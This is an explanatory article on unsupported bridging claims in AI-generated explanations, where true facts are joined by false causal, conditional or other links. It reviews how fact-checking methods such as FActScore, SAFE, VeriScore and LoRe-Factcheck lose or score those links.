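# Unsupported bridging claims in otherwise accurate AI explanations

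## What an unsupported bridging claim is

*LOREFACT* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which introduced a fact-checking dataset of the same name, uses the sentence "Because Mars has a smaller mass than Earth, it rotates slower than Earth" to show how a text can pass a check of each of its facts and still be wrong. Mars does have about a tenth of Earth's mass, and its day is roughly forty minutes longer. The error is the word "because". A planet's spin depends on things like the angular momentum it had when it formed, and a small mass does not make it slow. Venus has more than seven times the mass of Mars and takes 243 days to turn once.

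Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can produce sentences like this when people ask them to explain something. An explanation has to connect its facts with phrases such as "therefore" and "which led to", and each of these phrases makes a claim that can be right or wrong. Most methods for fact-checking AI answers test the facts one at a time. An answer can get a perfect score on such a test and still leave its reader believing in a cause that does not exist.

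A *bridging claim* states or implies that two or more facts are related, for example by cause, condition, time order, contrast or identity. The facts it joins are its *component facts*. A bridging claim is *unsupported* if the evidence that an evaluator has named for the check does not establish it, though the claim may still be true. A *fabrication*, by contrast, is an invented fact, event, figure or source. A 31-hour day for Mars would be a fabrication, and a reader could catch it by checking a table of the planets, whereas a false "because" is harder to look up.

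Evaluators often split a text into *atomic claims*, short statements that each carry one piece of information, such as "Mars has a smaller mass than Earth". They then ask whether the evidence *entails* each claim, meaning that if the evidence is true, the claim is true or beyond reasonable doubt. Entailment in classical logic is stricter, because the conclusion cannot be false if the premises are true. Few passages of ordinary prose meet that standard. A *rater* is someone who judges the quality or accuracy of a model's answer.

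An evaluator can't catch an unsupported bridging claim by checking only the component facts. Unlike "A and B," "B because A" can be false when A and B are both true. Both halves of the Mars sentence are true, as are both halves of "Because Mars orbits farther from the Sun than Earth, it has a longer year," but the link holds only in the second sentence.

### False, unsupported or just unstated

The Mars link is false, and an honest search would not find evidence to support it. Other links fail a check, or seem to, for reasons other than being false.

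Suppose someone gives a model two documents and asks for an answer based only on them. One records that the Indonesian volcano Tambora erupted in April 1815, and the other records that the summer of 1816 was exceptionally cold in western Europe and New England. The model writes that the eruption caused the cold summer. Climate scientists accept that link, so the answer is true, but the documents don't support it because neither one mentions the link.

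A summary of a medical record might call a patient insulin-dependent when the record lists type 1 diabetes but never mentions insulin. The inference is sound because people with type 1 diabetes need insulin, a premise any clinician would supply without noticing. If the record lists type 2 diabetes instead, the same inference is an error unless the record mentions insulin somewhere, since many people with type 2 do not take it. The two inferences look identical on the page, so the only way to tell them apart is to write out the missing premise and check whether it is true. Both examples come from a reader's comment on *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, a blog post by Reiter, a researcher on computer-generated text.

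"Supported" always means "supported by this evidence", while "true" needs no such addition. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply is true of the world but contradicts the passage. A researcher on summarisation would probably mark it wrong, and a researcher on general question answering would not. Liu and colleagues want every evaluation to specify its "reference world" (the body of information that decides what counts as true), the part of it that the model could see, and a policy for cases where sources conflict. A claim can then be judged true, false or unknown.

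That third value is important for bridging claims because a link can be unknown relative to the sources whether it is true or false. The Tambora link is unknown relative to the two documents but true according to climate science. The Mars link is also only unknown relative to an article that gives just the two planets' masses and rotation periods, and a checker needs to know something about how planets form to call it false. A claim can also be supported by its source and still be false, as when an answer repeats a magazine article that wrongly attributes the slow spin to the small mass.

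### Kinds of link

Xie and colleagues sort links into four relations: causal, conditional, temporal and concessive. An older paper on errors in machine-written summaries, *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021), puts wrong time order and wrong causal connection in a single category, the "discourse link error". A working list should also include two other kinds of link, identity and widened scope, because they too lead from true facts to a claim that the facts do not establish.

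| Kind | Example | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Since echolocation works by sending out sound and reading the echoes, bats use it mainly at night. | Both halves are true, but the way echolocation works does not explain the hours. |
| Conditional | If Earth had no axial tilt, its seasonal temperature changes would vanish completely. | Most of the change would go. Some would remain, since Earth's distance from the Sun varies. |
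| Temporal | To make the vaccine, scientists run successful human trials and then sequence the virus's DNA. | The source article has both steps, in the opposite order. |
| Concessive | Although aspirin goes back to a compound in willow bark, it can cause stomach bleeding. | "Although" implies that substances from plants are normally harmless. |
| Identity | Michael Jordan won six NBA titles and did influential research in machine learning. | Each fact is true of a Michael Jordan. They are two men. |
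| Widened scope | In a trial of men over sixty the drug prevented strokes, so it prevents strokes. | The trial gives no result for women or younger men. |

The bat and axial-tilt examples come from Xie and colleagues, and the vaccine example from Pagnoni and colleagues.

A conditional link, "if A, then B", commits the writer to neither A nor B, so there may be no component facts to check, only whether B depends on A. Concessive links are probably the easiest to overlook, because the faulty part is an expectation that the sentence assumes but doesn't state.

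Chiang and Lee (2024) studied the identity kind in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*. They showed that openly available models such as Llama-chat write paragraphs in which every fact is verifiable but the paragraph as a whole is false, because the facts belong to different people or things with the same name.

Widened scope fits the definition least well because it has only one component fact, the finding, and the link is an unstated assumption that the group studied represents everybody. It belongs on the list because the usual preparation for a fact-check does not catch it. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, that rewriting a claim to stand alone settles what "it" and "they" refer to, but not which population or period the claim covers, or whether it means "all" or "some".

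The same connective can express different kinds of link. "When" can introduce a time or a condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* notes that "because" may signal an argument, an explanation, a causal connection, a temporal order or emphasis. "The bridge is unsafe because it is rusting" gives a cause. "The bridge must be unsafe, because the council has closed it" offers the closure as evidence that the bridge is unsafe. An evaluator who reads the second sentence as causal will mark a reasonable inference as an error.

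### Links with no connective

Many links have no marker. One sentence in Xie and colleagues' data reports that ocean acidification has accelerated coral bleaching and, after the word "meanwhile", that reef fish have declined sharply in the affected regions. "Meanwhile" means only that the two things happened at the same time, but Xie and colleagues treat the sentence as an implicit causal claim, and most readers would surely take it that way.

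The order of facts can also imply a connection between them. "The company dismissed its auditor and restated its accounts" suggests a different story from the same two facts in reverse order.

Reiter's post gives a basketball example from his earlier work with colleagues. A computer-written match report states that Marc Gasol led the Grizzlies with 18 points, and the next sentence is "Isaiah Thomas added 15 pts". Thomas did score 15 points, but for the other team. The word "added" and the position of the sentence imply that he played for the Grizzlies, though no statement in the report is literally false.

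Implied links like this are harder to score because the evaluator must first decide what link a reader would infer, and readers may differ. Psychologists call the step a reader makes in their own mind a bridging inference, whereas a bridging claim is in the text. Checking only explicit connectives is more repeatable, but it would pass the sentence about Thomas.

### Older versions of the problem

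Philosophers have long called an argument with an unstated premise an *enthymeme*. Burke (1985) uses a stock example in *Unstated Premises*: "This wine can't be Port. If it were, it would be sweet." The missing premise is that the wine is not sweet. Burke borrows the term "gap-filler" for such a premise, which connects the stated premise to the conclusion.

When people disagree about an argument, they often disagree about the unstated premise that fills its gap. In November 2001 the US Vice-President, Dick Cheney, argued that people who enter the United States illegally are not lawful combatants and so do not deserve treatment as prisoners of war. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supplies the premise he left out, that only lawful combatants deserve such treatment. Someone could accept Cheney's stated premise but reject his conclusion by rejecting the unstated one.

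However, any argument can be made valid by adding a premise. For an argument with stated premises P₁ to Pₙ and conclusion C, one can add "if P₁ and … and Pₙ, then C", which logicians call the associated conditional. For Mars, this would be "if Mars has a smaller mass than Earth, then it rotates slower than Earth", which restates the step in dispute. In formal logic, an "if … then" statement counts as true whenever both halves are true, so on that reading the repaired Mars argument has only true premises. *The Problem of Missing Premises*, a chapter on the analysis of arguments, points out that the more generous people are in adding premises, the fewer fallacies they will find.

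The same presumably goes for raters. One who assumes there must be some reason for a link will pass links that a stricter rater fails, even if both know the same things. Raters can guard against this by writing down the weakest premise that would make the link work and checking it against the evidence.

Wikipedia's editors build articles from other people's publications, and its no original research policy forbids them from combining statements A and B, whether from one source or two, to imply a conclusion C that the sources don't contain. An editor may write "A and B, therefore, C" only if a reliable source has already published that argument about the topic of the article. The policy gives two versions of a sentence as an example. The first says that the United Nations exists to keep the peace, "but" there have been 160 wars since its creation. The second says that it exists to keep the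 peace, "and" there have been "only" 160 wars. Both versions state the same facts, but the first implies that the UN has failed and the second that it has succeeded.

The policy makes an exception for routine calculations, such as working out a person's age from two dates, provided that editors agree the result is correct and reflects the sources. In effect, it allows sound inferences whose missing premise is obvious and forbids nearly all others, even when the link is true. An editor with only the two Tambora documents would not be allowed to connect them. This suits an encyclopedia that refuses to publish new analysis, but it may be too strict for an AI system that people ask to reason across documents, because it would forbid much of what they want from the system.

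### Whether a bad link is a "hallucination"

The usual word for errors that a language model makes up is *hallucination*, but researchers do not agree on how to define it or whether it covers unsupported bridging claims. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 91 papers with the word in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error.

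Part of the disagreement is over what "hallucination" means. According to Liu and colleagues, summarisation researchers came to use the word for anything in a summary that the source document does not support, even if it is correct. The Tambora link is a hallucination by that definition. Later work often uses the word for statements that are wrong about the world, and by that definition, of the two links, only the Mars one is a hallucination.

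Whether an output contains a hallucination also depends on what the evaluator counts as a claim. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, an output *y* hallucinates if at least one claim in the set C(*y*) is false, where C(*y*) holds the atomic claims that *y* expresses. They write that whoever designs the evaluation decides how to fill that set. If the designer includes only "Mars has a smaller mass than Earth" and "Mars rotates slower than Earth", the Mars sentence contains no hallucination, but it contains one if the designer also includes "the smaller mass causes the slower rotation". Two evaluators could therefore use the same definition and reach opposite results. The survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) removes some of this freedom by listing "logical fallacy hallucinations" as a category beside factual and faithfulness errors.

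Kim and colleagues want to reserve the term for confident incorrectness, meaning incorrect responses that do not openly express uncertainty. Under that definition, "Mars rotates slower, perhaps because it is smaller" would not count. Reiter would instead count any statement that leads the reader to believe something untrue, even if the statement is literally true, which includes the sentence about Isaiah Thomas. He leaves open how to treat inferences that are likely but not certain.

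*Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad, 2024) describes a class of unsupported bridging claims called "circumstantial inferences". In one example, Greg and Betsy argue by text message over which of them can collect Johnny from kindergarten, and GPT-4's summary calls Johnny "their son", though neither of them says so. It is a fair guess, partly because parents don't need to remind each other whose child it is. Such inferences traditionally count as errors, but Ferracane and colleagues argue that they may be reasonable in casual conversation, while inferring diabetes from a doctor and patient's talk of blood sugar is more serious. In their sample of summaries by GPT-4 and a smaller model, Alpaca-13B, circumstantial inferences made up about 38% of all errors when counted as errors.

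## Splitting an answer into claims without losing the links

The usual way to check a long answer is to split it into atomic claims and verify each one, which researchers call decompose-then-verify. The splitting largely determines whether a bridging claim is checked. If the splitter writes down two facts but leaves out the "because" between them, no later step can find an error in that link.

### The standard procedure

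Suppose a model explains an outage this way: "Because the database crashed at 09:18 UTC, the website went offline. As a result, the company lost a day of orders. It should have planned better." Evaluating that answer takes six steps.

1. Split it. Software cuts the answer into sentences, and a language model breaks each sentence into atomic claims (decomposition).
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone (decontextualisation). "It" becomes "the company".
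3. Drop what nobody can check, such as the opinion about planning.
4. Retrieve evidence for each remaining claim, from a web search or a fixed collection.
5. Judge whether the evidence supports the claim, usually with another language model.
6. Average the verdicts.

Some methods filter before they split, and some do the first three steps in a single prompt. The average is the answer's *factual precision*. If C is the set of claims left after step 3, then

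factual precision = (number of claims in C that the evidence supports) ÷ (number of claims in C).

A link can disappear in any of the first three steps. Cutting the answer into sentences separates "As a result" from the event it refers to. Decontextualisation may then delete the phrase by design. *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) describes an earlier framework in which removing discourse markers is one of four standard edits. The filter can remove a link that reads like the writer's own conclusion. The score doesn't show these losses, because a missing claim is in neither the numerator nor the denominator.

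### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

The procedure became standard with FActScore (2023), which scored biographies written by language models against Wikipedia. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) quotes FActScore's instruction to the splitter: "Please breakdown the following sentence into independent facts". Asking for "independent" facts does little to encourage the splitter to include claims that connect two others.

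SAFE (2024) adds instructions to FActScore's splitting prompt, replaces pronouns and vague references in a separate step, and searches Google instead of Wikipedia. Because a short, cautious answer can easily get high precision, SAFE also measures recall. The evaluator chooses K, the number of supported facts a good answer should contain. Recall is the number of supported facts in the answer divided by K, capped at 1, and the final score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

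VeriScore (2024) filters, splits and decontextualises in one prompt. It keeps only verifiable claims, with their details of time and place. As later papers describe them, none of the three methods counts links separately, so a link affects the score only if the splitter includes it in a claim.

Researchers still build on these methods. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) tests its own scorer on FActScore's biographies and compares it with VeriScore. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 reports similar figures, including the share of factual claims that a grading model with web access found to be wrong and the share of responses with at least one major error. Here too, a false link counts as an error only if the grader treats it as a claim.

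### How the connective disappears

The sentence about the database comes from Tran, Mai and Le (2026), in *CREDENCE*, a system for splitting claims and repairing bad splits. Its prompt contains the rule "(A because B)->A, B", with matching rules for "but" and "so". The sentence becomes two claims:

- The database crashed at 09:18 UTC.
- The website went offline.

This output passes CREDENCE's automatic checks, which test whether each claim makes a single assertion, whether all names, dates and numbers are kept, and whether any claims repeat each other. No check covers the relation between the claims. If an expired security certificate had actually taken the site down, both claims would still be true, and the sentence would score 2 out of 2.

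A splitter that kept the link might do worse. The check for single assertions flags adverbial clauses, including "because" clauses, and the repair step then splits the claim there. So "The website went offline because the database crashed" counts as a defect. "The database crash took the website offline" makes the same causal claim but should pass because it has only one clause. One of the paper's test sets also has reference answers that split each sentence at its conjunction, and 72% of the sentences in its 100-example version contain "because". A splitter that drops the link will match those references well.

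The same paper has an example in which splitting helps. Two claims from SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims, state that a gene variant called APOE4 increases two chemical changes in neurons grown from stem cells. One claim ends with "delaying GABA neuron degeneration" and the other with "causing" it. The checker labeled both claims as supported when they were whole. Tran and colleagues then split each into three claims. The causal relation was in a verb, so it became a claim of its own, the last of the three: "APOE4 expression delays GABA degeneration" or "APOE4 expression causes GABA degeneration". The checker labeled the "delays" claim as supported and the "causes" claim as refuted.

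The benefit depends on how the evaluator combines the verdicts. The paper describes a majority vote in one place and, in another, a rule that a single refuted claim refutes the whole. Under a majority vote, the two supported claims about chemical changes would outnumber the refuted one, and the false sentence would pass.

The split also changed the claim slightly, because the original wording can mean that the chemical changes delay or cause the degeneration, while the third claim attributes it directly to APOE4. The verdicts in the table also look swapped, since a 2018 *Nature Medicine* study reported that such neurons did degenerate. The example is good evidence that splitting can isolate a causal claim, but not that the checker judged it correctly.

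### One false link among twenty facts

A longer report on the outage might contain 20 supported facts and one false link, that the database crash took the site offline. It concludes that the company should replace its database. Factual precision is 20/20, or 100%, if the splitter drops the link, and 20/21, or about 95%, if the splitter keeps it. With the link kept and K set to 20, F1@K is about 98%. Most readers would consider any of these scores very good, even though the report's only support for its recommendation is false.

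Adding one false link to n supported facts lowers precision by 1/(n + 1), so the link counts for less when an answer is split more finely. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) compared splitters on six sets of answers and found that FActScore's prompt produced about 23 claims per input, while the paper's own method produced about 8. If all those claims were supported, adding a false link would lower precision by about 4 percentage points with FActScore's prompt and about 11 with the paper's method. Counting responses with at least one major error, as OpenAI does, avoids this problem if the grader notices the link and considers it major.

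Padding has a similar effect. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CORE*, asked a model for a biography of the footballer Adil Rami, which scored 81.5%. They then asked for something obviously true about him, repeated in different words, and the result scored 100%. Their remedy, Core, gives each claim a weight and, before any claims are checked, picks the set with the highest total weight in which no claim entails another. In one example it cuts nine claims about Rami to four, and the score falls from about 90% to 75%.

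"B because A" entails both A and B, so under Core's rule it can keep either the link or the two component facts, but not all three. With equal weights, Core drops the link because the two facts together outweigh it.

Core's other weighting gives more to surprising claims: a claim with probability P gets a weight of −log P. The link then wins if

P(B because A) < P(A) × P(B).

This holds when A and B are independent, because the link requires A, B and something more to be true. It can fail when A makes B much more likely, which is common for causes and their effects. When the link is kept in place of A and B, a false link makes the sentence score 0 out of 1 instead of 2 out of 3. The two true facts no longer dilute the error, but the evaluator can't see that they were correct. The method also works only if the splitter listed the link as a claim.

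### Finer or coarser claims

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues ran several splitters on the same set of biographies. They counted how many claims per biography the original sentences supported, a measure they call DecompScore, and it ranged from 20.0 to 42.3 across splitters. The FActScore of the biographies also changed with the splitter.

The splitter with the highest DecompScore used hand-made examples inspired by the philosopher Bertrand Russell, for whom an atomic fact is a property of one individual or a relation between individuals. Wanner and colleagues count events as individuals, so "the crash caused the outage" is already atomic because it states one relation between two events. An evaluator can therefore split an answer finely and still keep its links. But DecompScore would not show whether a splitter had kept them, because it counts the claims present, and a splitter can score well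 by producing many small facts.

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, argue that atomicity has no clear endpoint. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" splits into a claim about each state, but the California claim could be broken down further to "California has implemented a ban" and finally "California exists". They leave atomicity out of their evaluation.

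Splitting claims before checking them has had mixed effects on accuracy. In Tran and colleagues' tests, it raised accuracy from 54% to 80% on SciFact but by only 0.2 points on FEVER, where most claims are already atomic. In the TriQua tests, Liu and colleagues gave the checker both the claim and the evidence, and checking the claim whole scored higher than every method that split it. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 86.2% without splitting and 85.9% with TriQua for one model, and 87.6% and 83.5% for another.

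The checker's size may explain part of the difference. Tran and colleagues used a model with 8 billion parameters, while these two had 397 billion and 122 billion. Perhaps a strong checker can assess a whole sentence at once while a weak one cannot.

The result most relevant to links comes from Hover, a set of claims that combine facts from several documents. With the larger model, VeriScore's full sentences scored 83.6%, TriQua scored 82.8%, and RefChecker, which reduces each fact to a triple of subject, relation and object, scored 77.7%. Liu and colleagues suggest that full sentences are slightly better at preserving the language that connects the facts. VeriScore's lead over TriQua is small, but the results favour full sentences over bare triples for this kind of claim.

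Much of the other evidence comes from biographies, which may contain few explicit causal links. In Tran and colleagues' sample of 1,000 compound sentences from Wikipedia, only 1.2% contained "because". A splitter that works well on such text could still be a poor choice for explanations.

### Adding context without hiding the error

Decomposition can conflict with decontextualisation, because the first removes information from a claim and the second adds it back. The DnDScore paper illustrates this with a false sentence from a biography of Quentin Tarantino: "He was one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema." Splitting it without context gives the claims that he was a director, that he was highly influential, and that he worked in 1930s cinema. The first two are true, but after decontextualisation all three mention the 1930s and are false.

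Wanner and colleagues scored biographies from 12 language models, and the average score ranged from 33% to about 62% depending on how they split, rewrote and checked the claims. Their proposed method, DnDScore, gives the checker a short version of each claim to judge and a longer version that shows who or what the claim is about.

Splitting can also create links. One example in the paper is a sentence saying that Liam Neeson first gained recognition in the mid-1990s for his role in *Schindler's List*. One of the resulting claims is that he gained recognition after the film was released. The original sentence suggests that order but does not state it. If such a claim fails, the splitter's error lowers the score of the model that wrote the answer.

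*Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives two criteria for how much context a claim needs. The claim should mean the same thing alone as it did in the answer. Among the rewrites that achieve this, the evaluator should choose the one that the most documents would support. For example, "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" is enough to identify her, and adding her date of birth would make the claim fail against any document that doesn't mention it.

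To measure the harm from too much context, they rewrote claims from ChatGPT answers and generated articles that supported the original fact but not the added detail. With a simple rewriting prompt, 13.4% of claims changed from supported to unsupported in the way the test was designed to detect, compared with 3.9% with SAFE's stricter prompt. On inspection, 72.5% of the first group and 43.8% of the second did contain too much context, or about 10% and 2% of all claims.

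Link claims are especially prone to this problem because they have to mention two facts. "The database crash at 09:18 UTC caused the website to go offline" fails if the crash happened at 09:28, even if it did cause the outage. The time belongs in the component fact. The link claim needs only enough detail to identify the two events, and the checker can see the full sentence alongside it, as in DnDScore.

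### Sentences that never reach the checker

Metropolitansky and Larson's splitter, Claimify, checks each sentence for ambiguity before splitting it. If a sentence has two readings and the context doesn't settle which is right, Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any parts that are clear. In their tests, it discarded 2.4% to 5.4% of sentences for this reason, depending on the model.

Metropolitansky and Larson discuss an ambiguity that matters a good deal for links. Suppose a sentence reports that John stressed how much executives had supported him, "highlighting the importance of mentorship". Either John highlighted mentorship, or the writer added this as an interpretation. They regard the writer's interpretation as unverifiable, which is reasonable for a remark about importance. But writers use the same construction for causes, as in "the database crashed, leading to an outage",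 and a filter that treats the second half as commentary would remove a claim that evidence could confirm or refute. An evaluator should therefore keep the discarded sentences and read a sample of them.

The paper's measure of coverage is also lenient towards missing links. It divides a sentence into pieces of information and counts a verifiable piece as covered even if the extracted claims only suggest it. Two facts side by side may well suggest a causal link that neither states. To test for links, an evaluator should count a relation as covered only when a claim states it.

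### Methods that record relations

Magomere and colleagues' splitter has a separate step for relations. It finds the checkable part of a sentence, rewrites it to make sense on its own, lists the relations in it (such as cause, time, comparison and attribution), and then writes the claims. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to do this, rewarding it for correct verdicts and well-formed claims. Its average macro-F1 across their six tests was the highest, at 71.75%, compared with 69.76% for VeriScore and 65.51% for FActScore's prompt.

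A splitter can list the relation between two claims and still leave it out of the claims themselves. In one of the paper's examples, the source sentence describes Lina Medina's quiet life after her son was born and adds that she "later married in 1970". The splitter lists a time relation, but its second claim is "Lina Medina married in 1970", without the "later".

The prompt may be partly responsible. Its final instruction is to preserve numbers, times, places, comparisons, negations and attributions, but not causes. An earlier instruction excludes "pure conclusions". The quality checklist used in training is applied to each claim separately, so a split loses no marks for leaving out a link. Magomere and colleagues did tell their human annotators that a split must preserve relations, but only as part of a broader criterion, and they give no separate figure for links.

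VeriFact (2025) looks for facts that extraction has missed or left incomplete, and estimates recall by comparing an answer with a reference list of facts. If that list contained links, an answer that omitted one would score lower on recall. But a false link in the answer could lower precision only if it were extracted as a claim.

TriQua stores a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, and attaches further details as labelled qualifiers, including one for the cause or reason. For example, it turns a sentence about the 2006 Nobel Prize for Physiology or Medicine into the fact that Andrew Fire received the prize, with qualifiers for the year, the co-recipient (Craig Mello) and the reason (the discovery of RNA interference). The main fact and the three qualifiers each count as one unit, so if only the reason were wrong, the sentence would score 3/4. The checker also marks which unit failed,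 so an evaluator could score the reasons separately.

With the largest Qwen model, TriQua's average error against human scores was 0.082 when it counted units separately and 0.092 when it judged each fact as a whole. But the human scores were shares of supported atomic facts, so the comparison favours partial credit. It cannot show that a false cause deserves the same weight as a wrong year.

Chains of causes are awkward in this format because a qualifier can modify only the main fact, not another qualifier. "The leak caused the explosion, which caused the fire" needs two main facts.

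### A rule for keeping links, and a test

The examples above suggest that a relation is safer as the main verb of its own claim than as a conjunction. An evaluator can put that into the splitter's prompt:

> Write each fact as its own claim. Wherever the text relates two facts, write another claim that briefly names both and states the relation as its main verb. Keep the direction of the relation and any hedge, such as "may". Do not add relations that the text does not express. Label each claim "fact" or "link".

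The prompt should include examples for the kinds of link that are easy to get wrong.

| Text | Facts | Link |
|---|---|---|
| Because the database crashed, the website went offline. | The database crashed. The website went offline. | The database crash caused the website outage. |
| The bridge must be unsafe, because the council has closed it. | The council has closed the bridge. The bridge is unsafe. | The closure is evidence that the bridge is unsafe. |
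| If the database fails, the website goes offline. | None. The text does not say that either event happened. | A database failure takes the website offline. |
| Although the drug comes from a plant, it can cause bleeding. | The drug comes from a plant. It can cause bleeding. | A drug from a plant would normally be expected not to cause bleeding. |

The filter for uncheckable material should not delete link claims. If nobody can check a link, the evaluator should record it as unchecked so that it stays visible. With the labels, the evaluator can also report a separate score for links.

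To test a splitter, take about a hundred sentences from the kind of answer under evaluation and count the connectives before and after splitting. The list should include conjunctions ("because", "so", "although", "if"), phrases ("due to", "as a result"), participles ("leading to") and verbs ("caused", "prevented"). The verbs are essential because a good split will often turn "because" into "caused". Someone should check the count by hand, since "since 2019" contains no link and a claim can keep its connective while swapping cause and effect. The figure to report is

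link retention = (links in the text that have a matching link claim) ÷ (links in the text).

A splitter that strictly followed CREDENCE's printed rule would score zero on "because". The evaluator should also count link claims that match nothing in the text, like the one about when Neeson gained recognition.

A quicker test, which needs no list of connectives, is to replace "because" with "and" in each sentence and split both versions. If both yield the same claims, the splitter is not recording the link, and a checker given only those claims cannot distinguish the two sentences.

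## Scoring the links as well as the facts

Even when a splitter keeps the links, an evaluator still has to judge them and decide how much weight to give them. Xie and colleagues have made the most direct attempt at this. Along with the LoReFact dataset, they built LoRe-Factcheck, a method for checking links, and LoReFactScore, which combines links and facts in one number.

### A dataset of planted errors

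Xie and colleagues chose 36 topics, from astronomy to law, and collected 30 questions on each topic that call for an explanation, such as why some economies experience hyperinflation. For each of the 1,080 questions, GPT-4o first wrote ten true and ten false claims about the subject, then joined some of them into at least two statements that each contained an error, and finally wrote a long answer around those statements. The answers average 819 words.

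The planted error could be a wrong link between true claims, or a link in which at least one claim was false. A fact-by-fact check can already catch a false claim, so only the wrong links between true claims test what is new in the method. The paper doesn't report how many of the planted errors were of this kind.

Three graduate students who had worked on fact-checking then labelled every statement that related two claims, including those GPT-4o had added without being told to. They recorded whether the claims were true, what type of relation joined them, and whether the relation held. Two students labelled each answer, agreeing 92% of the time, and the third settled disagreements. Of the 5,706 statements, 4,429 (78%) were false. Causal statements made up 59% of the total and conditional ones 27%.

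The human labels were necessary. The prompt that asked GPT-4o for true and false claims included a sample list, and one of the "false" claims in it is that the Moon's rotational period is not synchronised with Earth's. That claim is true as written, because the Moon turns once in about 27 days, matching its orbit, while Earth turns once a day.

### Two tracks and one score

LoRe-Factcheck cuts an answer into sentences, rewrites each one to make sense alone, and drops those that nobody can check. The remaining sentences go through two tracks. The content track is the usual procedure, with GPT-4o judging each atomic claim against three Google results. The logic track keeps the sentence whole:

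1. GPT-4o labels the main relation in the sentence as causal, conditional, temporal, concessive or none.
2. If there is a relation, the software searches for evidence about it and keeps the top three results.
3. Five models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B) judge whether the relation holds, and the majority decides.

Checking one answer takes about 110 model calls and costs about $0.32.

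A sentence with no relation gets its content score, which is its factual precision. A sentence with a relation gets a weighted mean:

sentence score = α × content score + β × logic score, where α + β = 1.

The logic score is 1 if the relation holds and 0 if it doesn't. Xie and colleagues set both weights to 0.5. In the sentence about Mars, both facts are true, so the content score is 1.0. The link is false, so the logic score is 0, and the sentence scores 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. The answer's score is the average of its sentence scores.

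That average can still be high when a report contains a serious error. Suppose the report on the website outage puts its 20 supported facts into ten sentences, one of which contains the false link. Nine sentences score 1.0 and one scores 0.5, so the report gets 95%. Plain factual precision gave the same figure when the splitter kept the link.

The method also misses some links. It assigns one relation to each sentence, so it checks at most one link in a sentence that has two. To check a link between sentences, such as one that begins "As a result", it relies on the rewriting step to include the earlier event in the later sentence, but the example in the rewriting prompt only replaces pronouns.

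Anyone who reuses the method should also decide how to score a link when the evidence neither supports nor refutes it. The printed prompt lets a model answer that the evidence supports the relation, refutes it or is irrelevant to it. The score allows only true and false, and the paper doesn't explain how "irrelevant" is counted. Counting it as false would group links that are wrong with links that three search results happened not to cover.

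### What the scores showed

Xie and colleagues compared their method with SAFE, VeriScore and Factcheck-GPT, which also splits answers into claims. They used LoReFact and a pilot set of 50 statements from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, chosen because they involved logical relations. "Links found" in the table is the share of links each method treated as something to check.

| Method | LoReFact: score | LoReFact: links found | PolitiFact: score | PolitiFact: links found |
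|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 93% | 3% | 58% | 40% |
| VeriScore | 93% | 1% | 61% | 22% |
| Factcheck-GPT | 89% | 1% | 58% | 52% |
| LoRe-Factcheck | 59% | 80% | 40% | 94% |

The older methods scored answers full of planted errors at about 90%. SAFE, for instance, split the sentence about bats and echolocation into four claims and passed all four. When Xie and colleagues switched off the logic track in their own method, its score rose from 59% to 89%, so checking the links accounts for nearly all of the difference between their method and the older ones.

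On the PolitiFact statements, SAFE missed 60% of the links, VeriScore 78% and Factcheck-GPT 48%. These rates are high, but much lower than on LoReFact. Perhaps a politician's short statement often consists of little besides the link, so a splitter is more likely to keep it. The pilot is only a rough guide because it used just 50 statements, chosen for containing links. It also measured only whether a method detected a link, not whether it assessed the link correctly.

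The drop on LoReFact is puzzlingly large. With a weight of 0.5, a false link can lower a sentence's score by at most 0.5, so to pull the average down by 30 points, the checker must have found false links in at least 59% of the sentences it scored. The annotators found only about four false links per answer. An 819-word answer would normally have thirty or more sentences, and even if the filter removed half of them, 59% of the rest would be about nine sentences. Either the reported average covers mainly the sentences with annotated links, which is not how the paper defines it, or the checker rejected many sentences that the annotators did not. A false-alarm rate for links would help settle this, but the paper doesn't give one.

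### Against a checker that always answers "false"

Because GPT-4o planted errors as instructed, 78% of the links in LoReFact are false. A checker that always answered "false" would be right about 78% of the time. Xie and colleagues report that their method judged links with 73.7% accuracy, which looks worse than always answering "false".

The two figures aren't strictly comparable, though. The 78% is a share of all 5,706 links. According to the paper's formula, the 73.7% is a share of only those links whose type the method identified correctly, and the paper doesn't report how many of those were false. If the proportion was about the same as among all links, the method did worse than the constant answer.

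However, the paper's other numbers suggest that the formula does not describe what was calculated. The paper reports 76.95% accuracy on causal links, which matches 2,584 of the 3,358 causal links. The method identified the type of about 2,756 of them, and no whole number out of 2,756 gives 76.95%. The figures for the other three relations follow the same pattern. So the 73.7% is probably a share of all links, with a link counted as correct only if the method got both its type and its truth right.

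On that reading the method does much better. It identified the type of about 4,490 links and judged about 4,206 (94%) of those correctly. On the paper's measure the method scored 73.7%, while a checker with the same type labels that always answered "false" would score about 61%, assuming false links are spread evenly.

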